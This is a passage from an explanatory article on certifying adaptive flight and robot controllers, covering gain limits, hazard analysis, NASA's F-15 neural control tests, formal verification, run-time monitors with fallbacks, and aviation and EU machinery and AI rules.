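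Proving the code correct doesn't show how the controller will behave. *Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software* (Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues, 2007) describes the fixed part of a neural network as an interpreter for rules the network has learned. Engineers could develop the interpreter to the highest aviation standard and still not know what the aircraft would do, because that depends on the rules.

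Some controllers respond to their surroundings without this problem. Many aircraft use gain scheduling, in which the computer looks up its gains in a table according to speed and height. Engineers can test every entry in advance. For this reason, *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study published by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), excludes gain scheduling, along with networks that engineers train beforehand and then freeze.

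### The part that stays fixed

Much of an adaptive controller never changes, and engineers can examine that part before approval.

| Part | Changes in use? | What engineers can check in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Gains or weights | Yes | Only the range they may take |
| Learning law | No | Whether learning is stable, under stated assumptions |
| Limits on the gains | No | Whether every permitted value is safe |
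| Monitor | No | Whether it detects trouble early enough |
| Fallback controller | No | Whether it can recover the machine |

The safety claim then has to cover a family of controllers. The closed loop must have the required property for every permitted value of θ and in every environment that meets the assumptions.

The aircraft equation used earlier, x′ = ax + bu, shows how this works. Let a = 1, and suppose damage may cut the strength of the controls, b, from 1 to anything down to 0.5. A limiter keeps the feedback gain k between −6 and −3. The coefficient of x is then 1 + bk, which is at most 1 + 0.5 × (−3) = −0.5. Because the coefficient is always negative, deviations die away at every permitted gain. Even a bug in the learning program could not make them grow, provided the limiter works.

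The claim stops holding if damage cuts b to 0.25, because the weakest gain then gives 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and deviations grow. The designer could move the gain range to between −12 and −5, which makes the worst value −0.25. But the undamaged aircraft might also fly with a gain of −12, and high gains can cause oscillation when the actuators respond slowly. Covering a wider range of damage therefore reduces the undamaged aircraft's safety margin somewhat.

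The speed of learning doesn't matter in this example because there is only one variable. A machine with two or more variables can be stable at every fixed setting of its gains and still become unstable if the gains change quickly. Engineers then have to limit how fast the gains change as well as how much.

Choosing where to put the limits is also difficult. Alexander and colleagues argue that limiting individual actuators could remove the benefit of adaptation, since an aircraft with a damaged wing may need unusual control movements to fly straight. They prefer to limit the motion of the whole aircraft, but do not settle how well a computer could calculate those limits in flight.

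### What hazard analysis has to add

Engineers doing a hazard analysis usually work out what each fault would do to the machine, but if the controller is adaptive, they also have to work out what it would learn from the fault.

A robot might set motor power by multiplying the requested speed by a gain, and slowly adjust the gain until the speed measured by its wheel sensor matches the request. If the sensor starts to read half the true speed, the gain doubles, and a robot told to travel at 1 metre per second travels at 2. With a fixed gain, the faulty sensor would not have affected the robot's speed. Even after the sensor recovers, the robot keeps travelling too fast until it has readjusted the gain.

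Adaptation can also hide damage. As the motor wears, the same robot raises its gain to compensate. If the gain started at 1 and has a limit of 2, the robot drives normally until the motor has lost half its strength, and any further loss slows it. The wear is easy to detect because the gain rises with it. A technician could inspect the motor when the gain reaches 1.25, which corresponds to a 20 per cent loss of strength.

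Jacklin (2008) warns in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* that software able to rescue a damaged aircraft could make a healthy one "un-flyable" if it malfunctions. The controller can also learn the wrong thing from sensor noise, which causes the parameter drift described earlier. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest a dead band, which stops learning when the signals are too small to be informative.

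An environmental survey could have an extra column for such effects. For a thick rug, the entry might be that the robot raises its motor gain to cross it, then lurches forward when it reaches smooth tiles.

Learning in one module can undermine another that has not changed. The robot described earlier detects obstacles at 0.8 metres and needs 0.7 metres to stop from 1 metre per second. If its driving module learns to go at 1.2 metres per second, the robot needs 0.96 metres to stop, so the avoidance module acts too late even though it still works as designed.

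Finally, Jacklin and colleagues expect computer restarts in flight, and add that a learner may settle on a different answer if it starts from different values. In the earlier example of an aircraft that had lost three-quarters of its control effectiveness, adaptation moved the gains from −3 and 2 to about −5.6 and 1.6. Engineers have to analyse restarts from both the factory values and the saved learned values. The factory values would make the damaged aircraft unstable again, while the learned values, if kept after a repair, would make the aircraft settle at only about 35 per cent of the rotation rate the pilot had asked for.

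### NASA's F-15

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System programme tested neural adaptive control on a piloted, heavily modified F-15 jet with small extra wings, called canards, in front of the main ones. According to Bosworth's *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System*, NASA's Ames centre developed the concepts, its Dryden centre ran the flights, the Institute for Scientific Research wrote the neural software, and Boeing supplied the conventional and research versions of the flight control software.

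The developers of the first generation introduced learning cautiously, starting with a network already trained on wind-tunnel data about how the aircraft responds to its controls. According to Tech Briefs, this network first flew without controlling anything, only processing flight data. Another program estimated the aircraft's actual characteristics in flight. Phelan reported in Flight International that a second network tracked the differences between these estimates and the trained network's values, and could add nodes as it learned.

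In the second generation, which flew in 2006, a conventional controller compared the aircraft's motion with a reference model, and a neural network learned a correction from the remaining error. The system did not try to identify what had gone wrong. The network, of a type called Sigma-Pi, multiplied functions of its inputs together and added up the products with adjustable weights. The neural software ran on a single research processor, while the aircraft's digital flight control system had four channels.

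In one test, the engineers froze one of the aircraft's two stabilators, the movable tail surfaces that provide most of the control in pitch and roll. Pulling back on the stick then raised the nose with only half the expected force and tended to roll the aircraft. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that adaptation generally improved the pitch response, but they also found a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft and amplify its motion. The pilot was adapting to the failure at the same time as the network, and a proof about the network alone does not account for the pilot's adaptation.

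In another test, the system had to cope with a sudden loss of stability in pitch. *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports better stability margins with adaptation switched on. Burken, Hanson and colleagues then describe improvements to the method in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*. The flights are good evidence that a network can help with some sudden failures. But they covered only a few simulated failures on one aircraft, with test pilots who were expecting them, so they are poor evidence of how often a network would do harm.

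The programme also produced a monitor called the confidence tool, which treats the network's weights as uncertain and calculates a range that probably contains the network's correct output. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues tried it in a simulator, where a canard failed at 20,000 feet and three-quarters of the speed of sound. The range was narrow before the failure, widened sharply afterwards, and narrowed again as the network learned.

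A narrow range suggests that learning has settled, but the network may have settled on something false. If a sensor has a steady error, the network can learn that error and the tool may report high confidence in the result. Jacklin describes a monitor that checks the control loop instead of the network's weights. NASA developed it for the X-38, an experimental crew return vehicle. The monitor moved the elevator and rudder slightly at chosen frequencies and used the response to calculate how close the controls were to instability.

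Gupta and colleagues also examined how the simulated aircraft handled. The network clearly reduced the jolt from some canard failures and made almost no difference to others. Even when fully trained, it did not restore the original handling of the aircraft with a damaged canard. The pitch response was delayed by about 26 milliseconds, compared with 5 in the healthy aircraft, and the damping was lower.

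### Tiwari's proof

Flight tests and simulations can cover only the failures that someone tries. In *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, Tiwari tried to prove properties of a neural controller for a whole range of damage. The controller was of the type that the F-15 system was based on.

Tiwari could treat roll, pitch and yaw separately. For each, let e be the gap between the desired and actual rotation rates, and z the total of e over time. Let δ be the network's mistake, meaning the difference between the correction it supplies and the true effect of the damage. The model is then

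e′ = −√2Ke − K²z + δ

z′ = e

where K is a fixed gain, equal to 3.5 for roll, 2.5 for pitch and 2 for yaw.

A proof needs something like a Lyapunov function, and there are infinitely many candidates. "Bounded" verification means searching only candidates of a chosen form. Tiwari chose V = e² + bz² and used a program called QEPCAD to look for a number b that works for every possible e, z and δ. If the search fails, the property may still be true, since a function of another form might prove it.

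Someone can check this case by hand with b = K²:

1. Differentiate V, which gives V′ = 2ee′ + 2K²zz′.
2. Substitute the two equations of the model. The terms containing ez cancel, leaving V′ = −2√2Ke² + 2eδ.
3. Take the weakest gain, K = 2, and suppose that the network's mistake never exceeds 1. Whenever the error is larger than 1, V′ is below −5.6 + 2 = −3.6.
4. V cannot fall below zero, so it can't keep falling at that rate. At some point the error must come back to 1 or less.

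The first property therefore means that, at any moment, the error will be within the bound at some later time, though it can leave again. With K = 2 and a perfect network, an aircraft with no error but an accumulated z of 2 drifts to an error of about 1.8 before it returns. A pilot close to the ground would also want a limit on the worst error.

The second property drops the assumption that the network's mistake is small. Tiwari proved that the squared error eventually falls, at least in the limit, to 0.05 times the squared mistake, which makes the error about 22 per cent of the mistake. QEPCAD had rejected a stronger version that required the error to reach that level in a finite time. The published numbers seem to fit rounded gains of 5 and 10. With the printed gain for yaw, the same algebra gives a factor of 0.125, which makes the error about 35 per cent of the mistake, so the result is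 weaker for yaw but still useful.

The first two properties do not show that the network learns anything, but the third does in part. It states that the combined system of aircraft and network is stable if the damage and the functions that the network uses as inputs both stay constant. Constant damage is a reasonable assumption for a missing piece of wing. Constant input functions are much harder to accept, as Tiwari recognises, because they depend on the aircraft's motion and change whenever it manoeuvres.

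Tiwari also examined recursive least squares, a standard learning method that some adaptive controllers use to estimate how a damaged aircraft responds. Suppose the true response is p − q, where p and q are two sensor readings, and the method's initial estimate is that neither affects the response. If p and q are always equal, the response is always zero. Every prediction is then correct, so the estimate never changes, and the prediction will be badly wrong the first time p changes without q.

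The readings in Tiwari's model of a flight controller were almost exactly of this unhelpful kind. Simulated random variations of 0.1 per cent helped only slowly, and the estimate was still 10 per cent out after 10,000 readings. Multiplying the data by a large constant made learning considerably faster, so the attempt at a proof had revealed both a weakness in the design and a way to reduce it.

### The software objectives that adaptation strains

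Civil aviation authorities normally judge airborne software against DO-178C, a guidance document that lists objectives for developing and checking it. Wilkinson and colleagues, from Honeywell and NASA, went through the objectives of DO-178C and its predecessor, DO-178B, with an adaptive flight controller in mind. Many caused no special trouble, such as following coding standards and keeping programs from interfering with one another. Others did:

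| Objective | Why adaptation makes it harder |
|---|---|
| Break requirements down completely | The software's behaviour depends on its operating history |
| Know the correct result of each test | It depends on what the controller learned before the test |
| Test normal and abnormal inputs | Each input can occur with an unlimited number of learned values |
| Show that tests have exercised the code | One test can run every line and still use only one set of gains |
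| Bound memory use and running time | The worst case may depend on what the system has learned |
| Show that no unintended function exists | Learning may produce behaviour that nobody specified |

They concluded that checking the software cannot by itself make an adaptive system safe. Engineers first have to set requirements for the whole system, including stable learning, limits on what it may learn, and smooth changes when adaptation switches on or off. Engineers also have to rely more on mathematical analysis and less on testing. This would require ways to sort learned states into a manageable number of groups and to measure how many of those states the checks had covered, and neither existed.

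Jacklin was more doubtful about analysis. The usual stability proofs don't show how fast a controller learns, and they depend on a description of the aircraft that damage may make inaccurate. Certification officials may also be reluctant to trust a proof that only specialists understand. Jacklin thought such proofs might never be enough and expected detailed simulation to fill the gap. Alexander and colleagues preferred to base the safety argument mainly on limits and monitors, because it is hard to make formal models of adaptive systems match reality.

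Of these, limits and monitors look like the most practical starting point, since they leave much less to prove. But analysis is still needed to show that the limits are safe and that the monitor acts in time.

Redundancy is also less useful for detecting faults in learning controllers. Aircraft designers often have two different programs calculate the same command, so that a disagreement reveals a fault. Jacklin points out that two learning controllers could reach the same result by different routes, and so disagree along the way even when both are working.

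### Switching to a simpler controller

Engineers use the term run-time assurance for the combination of a monitor and a fallback. The standards organisation ASTM International has published a standard practice for its use in aircraft, F3269. The neural aircraft controller described earlier used this arrangement, with a conventional backup. Protection modules do a similar job in a behaviour-based robot.

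Suppose that an adaptive controller flies a small delivery drone, and the hazard is hitting the ground while descending. The engineers might proceed like this:

1. They write a simple fallback controller that stops the descent, and verify that it can always slow the drone at 2 m/s² or more.
2. They work out the delay. The monitor checks the drone ten times a second, and the fallback takes 0.2 seconds to have an effect, so the total may be 0.3 seconds.
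3. They calculate how much height a recovery needs, assuming the worst command from the adaptive controller during the delay.
4. In flight, the monitor compares this height with the drone's actual height, and switches to the fallback before the margin runs out.
5. The adaptive controller gets control back only when the drone is well above the boundary. Otherwise the two controllers might keep taking over from each other.

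Step 3 is easy to get wrong. At a steady descent rate of 3 metres per second, the drone falls 0.9 metres in 0.3 seconds and needs another 2.25 metres to stop, a total of 3.15 metres. But if the adaptive controller is accelerating the drone downwards at 2 metres per second squared during those 0.3 seconds, the drone would fall 0.99 metres, reach 3.6 metres per second and need another 3.24 metres to stop, a total of 4.23 metres. With the boundary at 3.15 metres, it would hit the ground at about 2 metres per second, even though the monitor and the fallback had both worked.

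As with the braking filter described earlier, the argument holds however the adaptive controller chooses its commands, but it depends on the monitor having accurate readings. If both controllers and the monitor use the same faulty height sensor, all three will be wrong.

A cautious boundary causes more false alarms, and each one triggers a switch that may jolt the machine or interrupt its task. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest fading one controller out as the other comes in, though a slow fade uses some of the time available for recovery.

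### When the fallback cannot cope

The most serious difficulty is that designers add adaptation for situations that a fixed controller cannot handle. If one of the drone's motors is failing, only the adaptive controller may be able to keep the drone level. The fallback was verified on a healthy drone. If the fallback can slow the damaged drone's descent at only 1 m/s², it needs about 7.5 metres instead of 4.23, and it may not be able to keep the drone level. A monitor that switched to the fallback would then cause a crash that the adaptive controller could have prevented.

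Wilkinson and colleagues accept that some adaptive flight controllers may have no usable backup, and that it may be impossible to set safe limits on their gains in advance. The case for such a controller would depend entirely on analysis completed before the flight. Alexander and colleagues add that some damage is too severe for any controller to contain.

One answer is to make the fixed controller the default and keep the adaptive one in reserve. In the example that Wilkinson and colleagues analysed, the aircraft normally flies on a fixed set of gains. The adaptive part keeps learning in the background, but the aircraft uses its results only after a pilot or a health-monitoring system triggers the change. A healthy aircraft is therefore exposed to adaptation only if something triggers the change by mistake. This fits a principle proposed by Alexander and colleagues that adaptation should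 bring a benefit without adding risk in conditions that a conventional controller already handles.

But the trigger has to work quickly. Alexander and colleagues note that sensors usually cannot detect damage directly, so the system has to infer it from how the aircraft moves. It must then change over before the aircraft enters an unrecoverable state. A gust may look like damage for a second or two, and waiting to be sure uses up the time available.

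Many ground robots are easier to protect because they can stop. A wheeled robot can usually brake and wait for help if its controller seems unreliable. But a two-legged robot needs active control to stand, so cutting its power may make it fall on someone.

### The rules in late 2026

Aviation authorities treat systems that have finished learning differently from those that are still learning. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety calls the first kind "learned" and the second "learning". Engineers can assess a learned system before release because it stays fixed in use, and they can assess each update as a new version. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) excluded systems that learn during operation from its 2024 guidance on machine learning. It followed this with its first proposal for AI rules in November 2025. There is therefore a route towards approval for frozen networks, but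 developers still need to make a separate case for a network that keeps learning in flight.

For machines on the ground, the main European change is Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive that has no specific rules on learning, and is due to apply from 20 January 2027, the corrected date. If a safety function uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", an independent body has to assess it, and the manufacturer can't certify it alone.

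The Regulation also sets requirements that closely match the idea of a fixed part:

- The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover foreseeable hazards from the way the machine is meant to evolve.
- The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- The manufacturer must set limits for the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
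- The machine must record data about safety-related decisions by its software, and keep the data for a year.
- It must always be possible to correct the machine to keep it safe.

A robot that learns a better route across a warehouse could meet these requirements fairly easily if a separate, fixed system enforced its speed limit, but a robot that learned its own speed limit would have much more trouble. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is arguable whether the term covers a network that a manufacturer trains and then freezes.

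The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system broadly enough to include one that adapts after release. For high-risk systems that continue to learn, Article 15 requires developers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Article 43 normally requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documents for the first assessment. In the aircraft example, a provider might specify that the gain will stay between −6 and −3 and show that every value in that range is safe. A statement that the system will improve with use would be too vague to assess.

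The Act mostly leaves aircraft to aviation law. Its original timetable applied the high-risk rules to AI in products such as machinery from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028 at the latest, so manufacturers need to check the amended text for the date and for how the Act now applies to machinery.

Robot standards offer less guidance on learning. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots (new edition 2025), and ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, concentrate on hazards and on protective functions such as stopping and limiting speed. A manufacturer can keep these functions separate from anything that learns. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, describes ways for conventional components to supervise an AI component but sets no requirements. In 2025, ISO was working on a standard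 for robots that need active control to stay upright.
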